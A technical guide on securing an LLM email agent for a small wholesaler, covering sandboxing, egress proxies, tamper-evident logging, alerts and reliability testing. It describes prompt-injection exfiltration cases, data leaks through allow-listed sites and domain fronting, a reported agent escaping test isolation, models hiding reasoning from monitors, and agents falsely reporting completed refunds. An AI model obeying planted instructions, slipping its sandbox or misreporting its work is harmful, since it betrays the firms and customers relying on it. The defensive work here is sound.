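If an agent can run code, for example by using a command line, writing its own scripts or installing packages, the minimum should be a new microVM for each task, or gVisor if the firm's server cannot run microVMs. A plain container is a weak boundary for this work. *Steerability via constraints* uses containers only where the agent needs a GPU that is awkward to share with a virtual machine.

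If a firm's agent reads email from strangers, a stranger can influence the code it writes. The firm should treat that code as hostile even if it has no outside customers on its server, though some engineers would call microVMs excessive for a firm that runs only its own software. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for hostile code from many customers on one machine, and offer their lighter tool for a developer's workstation. *SideKernel* adds that the comparison with microVMs is not settled for every lighter tool, because it depends on which attacks the firm expects.

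An agent that only calls fixed tools needs less isolation. The model can choose which order number to look up, but it can't choose the code that runs, so an attacker would first have to find a flaw in the harness, a tool or a package. An ordinary container is enough here if it runs without administrator rights, can't change its own files and can contact only listed addresses. These restrictions take little work to set up because they are settings in standard container software.

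As an exception, a fixed-tool agent that accepts attachments from the public should open them in the stronger kind of sandbox. PDF readers and image converters are complicated programs, and attackers have long used malformed files to break them.

### Setting one up

The firm starts by separating the model server from the place where the agent's actions run. The server needs an expensive chip and the model's files, but no customer data beyond the current prompt and no passwords for business systems. The loop that calls the model should also stay outside the sandbox where code runs. Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent inside a virtual machine and found that any failure at start-up left users without a working agent. It then moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside, with little loss of security.

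Within the harness, too, the part that reads strangers' text should run under a different account from the part that holds the passwords. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested four popular agent programs, including OpenClaw. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message handling could interfere with the file checks.

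Each task gets a fresh workspace, which the harness destroys when the task ends. If a planted instruction survives in a leftover file, the agent may read it again during another customer's case. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which anything the agent writes outside its workspace exists only in memory and disappears with the microVM.

The workspace should contain only the files the task needs, read-only where possible. Ghosh's system copies a project into the microVM but leaves out the kinds of files that usually hold passwords and keys. Changes come back as a patch (a list of edits), and a program outside the microVM has to approve each file before anything reaches the real project. With this system, the developer who lost 48,000 files would have received a patch listing the deletions instead.

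Credentials also stay outside the sandbox. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a harmless-looking prompt got Claude to send out a cloud password file in 24 of 25 attempts. In Ghosh's design, the code inside the sandbox has only a placeholder, and a proxy outside replaces it with the real key on requests to one named address. The code can still use the key through the proxy, so the key's permissions have to be narrow.

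A program on a rented cloud server can often request details about the machine from a special internal address, usually 169.254.169.254. The response may include temporary credentials for the firm's cloud account, so the sandbox must never have access to this metadata address. It should not have access to the firm's printers, file servers or staff computers either.

All remaining traffic goes through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. The proxy holds the egress allow-list, the list of outside addresses that the sandbox may contact, and blocks all others. Ghosh's microVMs have no network card at all, so code inside them cannot go around the proxy. A connection to a listed site works roughly like this:

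1. The code asks the proxy for a site by name.
2. The proxy finds the name on the allow-list. If the name is missing, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and otherwise fails.
3. The proxy looks up the site's numerical address and refuses internal and metadata addresses, whatever the allow-list says.
4. It connects to the exact address it has just checked. If it looked the name up again, an attacker who controlled the name could switch it to the metadata address in between.
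5. It checks that the encrypted connection names the same site as the original request.

The sandbox should not look up domain names itself, because a program can hide stolen data in the name it looks up. Ghosh cites a case at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside service through a channel that the network filter did not cover. Filtering by IP address is also too coarse, as Wang and Zheng point out, because one address can serve both a permitted site and an attacker's.

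The last step is to cap resources, time and spending. The container in *Steerability via constraints* allows at most 200 processes and a fixed amount of memory and processor time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of "sponge attacks", in which someone sends input designed to exhaust a system's computing power. An agent stuck in a loop can do the same by accident.

Suppose the wholesaler's model needs about four runs, of three seconds each, to handle the café's complaint. A loop that started at six in the evening would reach 16,800 runs by eight the next morning. With a cap of 15 runs per case, the harness stops the loop after 45 seconds and passes the case to a clerk. A second cap of 600 cases a day, three times the normal load, protects against a flood of emails. On the firm's own hardware, a runaway agent mainly causes delays. If the agent also uses a paid service,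 such as a parcel carrier's tracking system, an engineer should set a spending limit in that account too.

### The wholesaler's layout

The wholesaler's setup has five parts on a private network. The harness is split between two of them so that the code that reads email never holds a password.

| Part | What it holds | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The weights and the current prompt | Nothing; it only answers the case handler |
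| Case handler, in a container | One customer's email and the agent's loop | The model server, the attachment reader and the tool runner |
| Attachment reader, in a microVM | One attachment | Nothing |
| Tool runner, in a second container | The policy gate, the four tools and their passwords | The order database and the proxy |
| Proxy | The egress allow-list | The mail provider and the accounting provider |

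The tool runner fetches the café's email, which has a PDF delivery note attached, and passes both to the case handler. The case handler starts a new microVM, gives it the PDF and gets back plain text of limited length. The microVM and everything in it are deleted after at most 30 seconds. If the PDF exploits a flaw in the PDF reader, the attacker controls only an otherwise empty machine with no network access for that time. The attacker can still choose the returned text, so the harness treats it like any other part of a stranger's email.

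The model then writes its tool calls, and the case handler passes them to the tool runner. The policy gate there checks each call, and a clerk approves the credit and the reply. An attacker who took over the case handler could submit tool calls, but the gate would still check each one, and the case handler holds no passwords to steal. The harness also sends its records to a separate machine, where the agent cannot alter them.

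The egress allow-list has two entries. It excludes websites that distribute software packages, because an engineer downloads updates on another computer, checks them against the lock file and copies them over. Both containers use the settings from *Steerability via constraints*: no administrator rights, read-only system files and fixed limits on processes and memory. Building this would probably take one engineer a week or two, mostly for the attachment reader. A firm that can't spare the time could have the agent ignore attachments at first and let clerks open them as they do now.

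The engineers also have to check that the barriers work. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections in the four agents failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities, and that running the agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code suggests trying to create a file outside the permitted folders as a simple test. The wholesaler's engineers run that test inside the attachment reader and both containers. They also try to open an unlisted website, request the metadata address, start a thousand processes and run past the time limit. Every attempt should fail. The engineers repeat the tests after each update.

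### What gets past a sandbox

An agent can leak data through an address on the allow-list. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher reported a vulnerability in Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's servers to work. The attack used a file that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

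Anthropic concludes that an allow-list entry grants access to everything the site can do, including uploads to other people's accounts. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credential. The wholesaler's mail provider poses the same problem, because thousands of other companies may reach it at the same address. The wholesaler's proxy should therefore add the firm's credential to each request and reject requests that carry any other, which requires decrypting the traffic to that provider.

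Many proxies do not inspect the contents of traffic. Anthropic and Docker both warn in their documentation that allowing a broad site such as github.com, where anyone can post files, may let data out. Both also mention domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site when it opens an encrypted connection and then requests a different site inside it. Allowing only a short list of specific addresses reduces both risks.

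Anthropic also found that the parts it had built itself were the weakest. Its custom proxy failed, while the virtual machine software and gVisor held up. A firm with two engineers should use an established proxy and write as few of its own rules as possible. Ghosh's system is a useful design to copy, but it is an early version that has passed only its developer's tests.

Separate sandboxes can also stay connected through a shared service, such as the database in the Replit case. The joint guide describes a customer support ticket agent that is not sufficiently isolated from other agents. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Chat systems can also connect agents. After the password exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt that had worked on Slack until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read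 Slack.

The wholesaler therefore gives the test copy of its agent a separate mailbox, database and file storage, with invented customers. The test and live copies can share the model server, since a second AI chip is expensive. A runaway test could slow down real cases, and a flaw in the server would expose both copies. For a firm this size, these risks are probably acceptable if tests run outside business hours.

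The isolation can fail. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models and had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The wholesaler's small model is much less capable and has no command line it could use to attempt an escape. The firm should still install fixes for the kernel and the virtual machine software within days, and use a separate machine to store anything it cannot risk losing.

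A sandbox cannot stop the agent from doing harm with a business tool it is allowed to use. If the agent requests a credit for breakages that a customer made up, no code leaves its container, every connection goes to a permitted address, and the accounting provider receives a valid request. A reply that quotes another customer's prices would also leave through the permitted mail provider. The wholesaler's only protections against these losses are the limits in its policy gate and the clerk who reads the screen.

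## Logging what the agent does and watching the logs

A wrong credit that gets past the policy gate and the clerk may go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the wholesaler credits the café $1,020 in January and claims the money back from the carrier. In February, the carrier produces a delivery note that shows no damage. The café may have lied, the model may have misread the café's email, or someone else may have written the email. To find out which, the engineers need a log of who asked for the credit, what the agent read, what it did, on whose authority, and which release bundle was running. A release bundle is the exact set of model weights, prompts, tool definitions, settings and approved memory that the firm deploys as one version.

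### One record

The harness writes a record for each step the agent takes. This is the record for the café's credit, with long values shortened. The names that begin with `gen_ai` come from a shared standard, and the wholesaler chose the rest.

```
WHEN
  time                         2027-01-14 10:19:07 UTC
  trace_id                     7c1e09b2a4f84d5e...
  span_id                      b81f3a5520c9e6d7
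  parent_span_id               20d94be7716f03aa
  written_by                   tool runner
WHO ASKED
  customer                     C-2071
  sender_check                 passed
WHAT THE AGENT READ
  email M-55310                from outside    fingerprint 9f2c61...
  attachment M-55310-1         from outside    fingerprint 03be7a...
  order 88213                  own database    fingerprint 41d0c8...
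WHAT IT DID
  gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name             issue_credit
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   order_id 88213, damaged_cases 12
  amount                       $1,020
  result                       booked as ledger entry CR-11873
ON WHOSE AUTHORITY
  gate                         rules version 6, all checks passed
  approval                     A-3907, clerk 04, 10:19:05, used once
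  credential                   agent-credits (issue credits only)
WITH WHICH VERSION
  release_bundle               mail-agent-14
CHAIN
  previous_hash                e57a90...
  hash                         2b8c4f...
```

The tool runner also writes a shorter record just before it books the credit. If the server crashes before the longer record is written, an engineer will find only the shorter one and know to check the ledger. The gate also records the calls it refuses, because a series of refused credits from one sender may be the first sign of an attack.

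### Linking the steps of one task

The café's email leads to four model runs, three tool calls and a clerk's approval, spread over several machines. To keep them together, the harness creates a random trace identifier when the email arrives and attaches it to every later step. Each step, called a span, also has its own identifier and that of the step that started it, so ordinary software can draw the whole case as a tree:

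```
invoke_agent mail-agent               10:14:02
  chat qwen3.8-27b                    10:14:02
  execute_tool look_up_order          10:14:05
  chat qwen3.8-27b                    10:14:05
  execute_tool issue_credit           10:14:08
    policy gate holds the credit      10:14:08
    clerk 04 approves                 10:19:05
    accounting system books it        10:19:07
  chat qwen3.8-27b                    10:14:08
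  execute_tool draft_reply            10:14:11
  chat qwen3.8-27b                    10:14:11
```

If an outside accounting provider has no field for a trace identifier, the tool runner can put the identifier in the credit's memo line so that anyone looking at the ledger can find the case.

The names in the tree follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for the records that software produces. A firm that uses these names can change its log viewer without rewriting its harness. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for a run of the agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call, along with fields for the agent's name, version and conversation.

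OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Names in the conventions may change, so the engineers should note which version they use.

A firm that logs only the standard fields will also find gaps after an incident. OpenTelemetry makes recording message text optional and warns that the text probably contains personal data. Without that text, the log shows that the model ran but not what it read. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. The wholesaler's own fields fill both gaps.

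### What a list of tool calls leaves out

The simplest log lists the agent's tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that this misses the cause of many failures, because they often start when the harness moves information from one place to another. For example, a harness may summarise a long conversation to save space and drop a restriction the user set. In one test the paper cites, such summaries kept on average only 17% of users' restrictions. A list of tool calls would include the forbidden action but not the summary that led to it.

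Their November 2026 paper therefore has the harness write a record at every such move, including when the agent reads something, saves a memory, acts or goes back to an earlier state. Each record has six parts:

1. the type of move, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous record;
2. which component acted, which person or organisation is responsible, and the approval it relied on, with a count of how often that approval has been used;
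3. identifiers and hashes of everything that went in, labelled by how far the firm trusts the source and how sensitive the data is;
4. the same for everything that came out, with pointers to the full text;
5. the checks that ran, their results and any restrictions still in force;
6. for actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved state, including what the inference server still holds in its cache.

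Shah and Kathrotia tested the format on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as an approval used twice or a memory that had lost its source.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Exact step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry's AI fields | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All six parts | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The same people designed the format and the faults, and the format has a field for nearly every fault, so a real deployment would probably do worse than 98.3%. The results from removing fields are more useful to a firm that wants a shorter record. The log identified the exact step in only 48.3% of faulty runs without the links between inputs and outputs, and in 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers. Comparing hashes and identifiers, without a language model, caught 91.7% of the faulty runs.

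The wholesaler can leave out the parts about summaries and handoffs, because its cases are too short to need summarising and it has no second agent. It keeps the links and the approvals, and adds the release bundle.

### Who writes the records

The harness has to write the log because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. If the model kept the log and read a planted email claiming that the accounts department had approved a $900 credit, it could record the approval as fact. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that used a simple check on where text came from. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. The harness can avoid this by labelling each tool result according to the call that produced it and ignoring any claim in the text about its origin.

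The engineers should also save any reasoning the model writes down but, given the findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), treat it as an incomplete record of why the model acted. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The wholesaler's model is much weaker, but deciding on a credit for broken cases is also much easier, so the model may be able to do it without writing down its reasoning.

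The agent must have no write access to the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

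The wholesaler keeps its logs on a separate machine, where the harness's credential can add records but cannot read, change or delete them. A single program writes all the records, which avoids the lost entries seen in Jing's tests. Shah and Kathrotia's design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the store, so the finance manager, who does not run the agent, holds the log machine's administrator password.

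The last two fields of the sample record make tampering visible. The log machine computes each hash from the record and the hash before it:

hash(n) = SHA-256( record(n), hash(n − 1) )

If someone changes the amount in record 100, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 101. An intruder with full control of the machine could recompute every later hash, so every evening the machine emails the newest hash and the number of records to the finance manager. A rewritten log will not match the emails already sent.

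None of this helps if an action never reaches the log. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels as an unsolved problem. But the systems the agent calls keep their own records, so every 15 minutes a script compares the credits in the accounting ledger and the messages in the mail provider's "sent" list with the approvals in the log. This covers the two ways the wholesaler's agent can affect the outside world, but data that left by some other route would not appear in either record.

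### Secrets and personal data

Engineers can use a log to explain a disputed credit only if it contains the customer's name, address, prices and complaint. Those details make the log a good target for a thief, because it holds in one place what the firm otherwise keeps in several systems. Leaving out the text of messages would protect customers, but the engineers could no longer tell whether the café wrote 12 cases or two in its email.

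The wholesaler handles this with two stores. The log holds the records, with identifiers and fingerprints in place of text. An encrypted store holds the emails, prompts and replies. Only two named people can open it, and the log records each time they do. The firm deletes the text after 90 days and keeps the records longer, within the legal retention periods that apply to it.

The fingerprints are keyed hashes. An ordinary hash of an email address offers little privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret, so an outsider cannot test guesses. Deleting an email leaves the chain intact, because the chain covers only the fingerprint. After that, the engineers cannot rerun the case, but if the café later produces its own copy, they can check whether it is the email the agent read.

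Neither store should contain secrets. Nobody can edit the log afterwards, so before writing anything, the harness searches for strings that look like passwords, access keys or card numbers and replaces them with a note such as "card number removed". Such searches miss unusual formats. To test them, an engineer sends the test copy of the agent an email with a made-up key and card number, then looks for both in the logs.

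### How much there is to store

Storage is a small problem even for a busier firm. Suppose one handles 1,500 tasks a day, with 40 steps each and 8 KB of new text and fields per step:

1,500 × 40 × 8 KB = 480,000 KB, or about 480 MB a day.

That is about 175 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. The wholesaler's 200 emails, at about ten steps each, produce 16 MB a day and less than 6 GB a year.

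These figures assume that the harness saves only what is new at each step. A harness that saved the whole context each time would store 8 KB at the first step, 16 KB at the second and 320 KB at the fortieth. The total would be 6,560 KB per task and almost 10 GB a day, which is about 20 times as much and nearly all repetition. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that repetitive logs make it harder to find anything. Saving the new text and one hash of the complete prompt is enough for an engineer to rebuild the prompt later and confirm that it is exact.

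The records themselves are tiny. Shah and Kathrotia's averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

### Alerts worth waking someone for

A firm will run out of staff time to check alerts long before it runs out of disk space for logs. The busier firm's agent takes 60,000 steps a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 600 false alerts. At five minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours a day. The wholesaler's agent takes 2,000 steps, so its engineers would get 20 false alerts and spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on them. After a few weeks, they would probably stop reading alerts carefully.

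Poor records make this worse. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, checks based on the OpenTelemetry log flagged 35% of harmless runs, largely because the log didn't record approvals, so approved actions looked the same as unapproved ones. At the wholesaler, the same rate would mean 70 flagged emails a day.

It helps to start from what an engineer will put up with. If that is one pointless call a month, and the wholesaler's agent takes 60,000 steps a month, an alert may be wrong at most once in 60,000 steps. A detector that judges whether behaviour looks unusual is unlikely to be that accurate. A fixed rule can be, if it covers something that never happens in normal operation. The event should also be one that could do more damage before morning. Five alerts meet both conditions:

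| Alert | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A credit or sent email has no matching approval in the log | Something has bypassed the policy gate |
| Someone uses one of the agent's credentials from any machine but the tool runner | A thief has the credential |
| A container or the attachment reader tries to reach an address it may not contact | Hostile code is running there |
| A hash in the log does not match, or someone tries to change or delete a record | Someone is covering their tracks |
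| The log machine receives nothing for 15 minutes | Logging has failed, so the other alerts may not work |

The last alert needs a "heartbeat", a short test message that the harness sends every five minutes, because there may be no email to log on a quiet night. The third alert needs some preparation first, because some packages check for updates automatically and would trigger it.

Ordinary security monitoring may miss an attack through an agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests in which IBM researchers attacked commercial agent products in 2025. In one, they hid instructions in a bug report and got the agent's container to connect to an outside server, which gave them control of the container. The existing monitoring did not flag this activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than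 an outside address. The third alert would have fired at the first attempt to connect.

Whoever takes the call pauses the agent before investigating. Once a month, an engineer triggers each alert to check that the phone rings.

Everything else goes on a list that an engineer reads each morning. It covers refused credits, daily limits reached and loops that the harness stopped. These can wait because the software has already blocked the action. The list should also include tasks the agent failed to do. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of coding agents in which duties left undone outnumbered forbidden actions. An unanswered complaint causes no error, so the list compares the emails received with those the agent answered or passed to a clerk.

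### Reading a weekly sample

Somebody has to read whole cases, because fixed alerts will not reveal that the agent has become curt with customers or has started accepting vague claims. Each week the wholesaler picks 20 of about 1,000 emails at random and adds ten in which the gate refused a call or a clerk changed or rejected the agent's work. It adds these because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving such cases priority. Reading all 30 takes two and a half hours at five minutes each.

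Each week's 20 random cases will probably reveal a common fault but may miss a rare one. If a fault affects 10% of emails, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is 18% in one week and 93% over 13 weeks. These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault, so the reader should be a clerk who knows the orders and did not approve the cases in the sample.

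AISI describes a common arrangement in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and reasoning. The wholesaler could run such a model overnight and let it suggest a few more cases for the sample. The wholesaler should not let it remove any cases, because the emails it reads may contain planted instructions.

The clerk should read each email in plain text, as the model received it. In the IBM tests, the attackers put their instructions inside a link with no visible label, so the agent read them but anyone viewing the page normally saw only blank space.

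## Testing whether the agent does its job reliably

A firm can find many faults before customers encounter them by running the agent on past cases in a copy of its systems, before release and after every change. Weekly log reviews reveal these faults only afterward. The test cases in this section are honest emails, because attacks need separate tests.

### Why public scores are not enough

The wholesaler's model has a public score on work similar to the wholesaler's. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and changes records. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. A run counted as a success only if it left the database in exactly the required state, and a few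 tasks also had rules for the final reply.

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, but that average is a poor guide to how well it would handle damage claims at a wholesaler. It scored 64.0% on retail and 45.7% on the consultancy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.6% on retail and 8.3% on insurance. The wholesaler also has its own prompt, tools and customers, none of which are in the benchmark. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions.

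Benchmarks can contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known customer service test, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the test and used a less restrictive harness.

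### Succeeding every time

If each task succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent tasks all succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 tasks without a mistake, and the wholesaler receives 20 emails in less than an hour.

Li and colleagues' repeated runs show how far average success and dependable success can differ.

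| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 runs | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43.3% | 84.6% | 6.0% |

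A firm choosing by average success rate would pick GPT-5.4 over GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra is much more reliable. The open-weight models can complete most of the tasks at least once, but they repeat their successes far less often than the best closed models do.

If Qwen had a 51.7% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row would be about two in a million. The estimated chance is 10.9% because Qwen almost always succeeds on some tasks and rarely does on others. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 38 tasks and in none on 54. Testing is therefore most useful to the wholesaler for finding out which types of case the model handles every time, so that the rest can go to clerks.

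Other studies found similar gaps. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates a computer screen completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used ten different cases of each type of task instead of repeating one case, which is closer to the wholesaler's work because customers rarely send the same email twice. An agent that called ready-made tools did not get all ten cases right for any type of task with any of the four models tested.

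Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 closed models, released over about two years, five times on each task. Newer models were only slightly more reliable than older ones, while accuracy rose much more. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. Many models handled failed tool calls well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, which is mildly encouraging for the wholesaler, though the study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each.

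### The firm's own test set

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The wholesaler's agent has no failures yet, but the firm has a year of email and knows how its clerks handled it. Two clerks choose 50 cases from that email.

| Kind of case | Number | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 12 of 40 cases arrived smashed | A credit for 12 cases and a reply |
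| Rare | 10 | The order already has a credit for some of the same damage | A credit for the remaining damage only |
| Ambiguous | 10 | "Quite a few were broken" | No credit, and a reply asking how many |
| Stop and ask | 10 | The customer disputes an earlier credit and mentions a lawyer | No credit or reply, and the case goes to a clerk |

Each test case needs one clearly correct result, even when the email is ambiguous. The two clerks write down their answers separately, and if they disagree, the firm has to settle its policy before it can test the agent. An engineer then works through each case using only the agent's tools, to prove that the case can be solved. If the agent later fails a case in every run, Anthropic advises first suspecting a fault in the test.

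A fifth of the test set is a reasonable share for cases in which the agent should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, separates tasks in which the agent should go ahead, divert the work or stop. Across three attempts, the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash was fairly consistent on tasks where it should go ahead but unreliable on those where it should stop. On the tasks that called for diverting the work, 11 of 13 agents got none right on all three attempts. A set made up only of ordinary complaints would miss such weaknesses, while a set with too many stop cases would favour an agent that hands everything to a clerk.

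The clerks also reword each ordinary case, for example as "a dozen turned up in bits". The agent should issue the same credit for both versions.

### A test copy, graded by its final state

The isolated test copy runs the same release bundle and policy gate as the live agent. Its data comes from past cases. A script replaces the real names, addresses and prices with invented ones, keeping them consistent so that each email still matches its order. A clerk then checks for real details that the script missed.

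Every test run starts from the same saved state, so that the agent can't see work left by earlier runs. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage in some internal tests because it could read the project history from earlier runs. The test copy also approves every held credit automatically, because a careful clerk would catch the agent's mistakes before they showed up in the results.

After each run, a script compares the database and mailbox with their starting state. For the café's complaint, it expects these changes:

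```
case 17: 12 of 40 cases smashed
  ledger   + 1 credit: order 88213, 12 cases, $1,020
  drafts   + 1 reply to the sender; any credit it mentions is $1,020
  nothing else has changed
```

The agent's own report is poor evidence that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that it had not completed. Across all failed runs, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often concluded in its written reasoning, without checking, that the action must have worked.

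Checking for a successful tool call is not much better. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs and found that 81% had ended normally after at least one call that changes data. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made an unwanted change, which a script that checks only for the expected credit would miss.

The final state can also be right by luck, as when the agent credits 12 cases without opening the order. Advani cites a study that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. The wholesaler's script therefore checks the log for an order lookup before any credit. It also counts each call the policy gate refused as an agent error, even though the gate prevented any harm. The script should not otherwise require a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not expect.

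### When a model may grade

A script can check an amount or an address, but it can't reliably detect a rude reply or a promised delivery date that nobody agreed to. A language model can grade replies for these problems if the firm checks its grades against people's, but the firm should not use it to decide whether the agent did the task.

Advani gave five models records of an agent's runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

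*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found much better agreement between a model and human graders, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The model had notes listing what each run should achieve, and the researchers took a majority vote over several gradings. The results may differ because Advani selected many runs in which the agent had falsely claimed success, which are the hardest for a grader that relies on text. Either way, a model should get one narrow question at a time, such as "Does this reply promise a date?" Anthropic also recommends letting it answer "Unknown".

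To check the grader, the wholesaler can copy the procedure in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), where three experts graded 100 runs. The experts had the same information as the model but did not see its verdicts. The wholesaler has two clerks grade 100 draft replies, including 30 that an engineer has spoiled on purpose.

The firm should count both the bad drafts the model passes and the good drafts it fails. A model that passed every draft would agree with the clerks on 70 of the 100 but catch none of the 30 they rejected. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two graders' judgments with people's on 128 runs of a phone agent. The grader that judged each run as a whole was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. The one that judged step by step was too lenient on 188.

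### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time solves

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 20 failures in the 2,000 tasks that make up two weeks of email at the wholesaler. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two.

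The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live work. Running 50 cases ten times each gives 500 runs but tests only 50 different emails. If all 500 succeed, the agent is very dependable on those 50 emails, yet it could still fail on up to about 6% of other emails like them. The firm needs repeated runs to find inconsistency, and it also needs new cases to find situations the agent can't handle.

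### A release threshold for the credit tool

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing starts and keeping measures separate instead of combining them into one score. For the credit tool, the wholesaler can work out the minimum from the cost of an error.

1. A clerk needs about six minutes to handle a credit by hand and three to check the agent's work. At $30 an hour, the agent saves $1.50 per credit.
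2. The average credit is $200. If the firm never recovers a wrong one and spends $40 of staff time on it, the error costs $240.
3. Clerks will stop some errors. Until the wholesaler has results from its own planted errors, it assumes that clerks miss 86%, as the testers did in Anthropic's approval experiment.

The agent breaks even at the error rate *f* where

*f* × 0.86 × $240 = $1.50, so *f* ≈ 0.7%.

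If one credit in 50 were wrong, the errors would cost about $4.13 per credit, more than the $1.50 saved. The firm would lose money even if a clerk checked every credit.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.7% requires testing the agent on about 430 different credit cases with no errors, or about 680 with one error. The wholesaler issues some 7,500 credits a year, so the engineers can draw the cases at random from its records. The ledger supplies the expected amounts, and a clerk checks every mismatch in case the original credit was wrong. At 12 seconds each, 430 cases take 86 minutes.

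If the agent fails, the engineers can change the prompt, but they then need to test it on 430 new cases. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passed the old cases, and the bound would no longer be valid.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If clerks caught half the errors, the break-even rate would be 1.25% and 240 error-free test cases would be enough. If a typical wrong credit were close to the $1,500 cap, the rate would be about 0.1% and the test would need more than 2,600 cases. Clerks also make mistakes when they work by hand, which raises the error rate the firm can accept from the agent.

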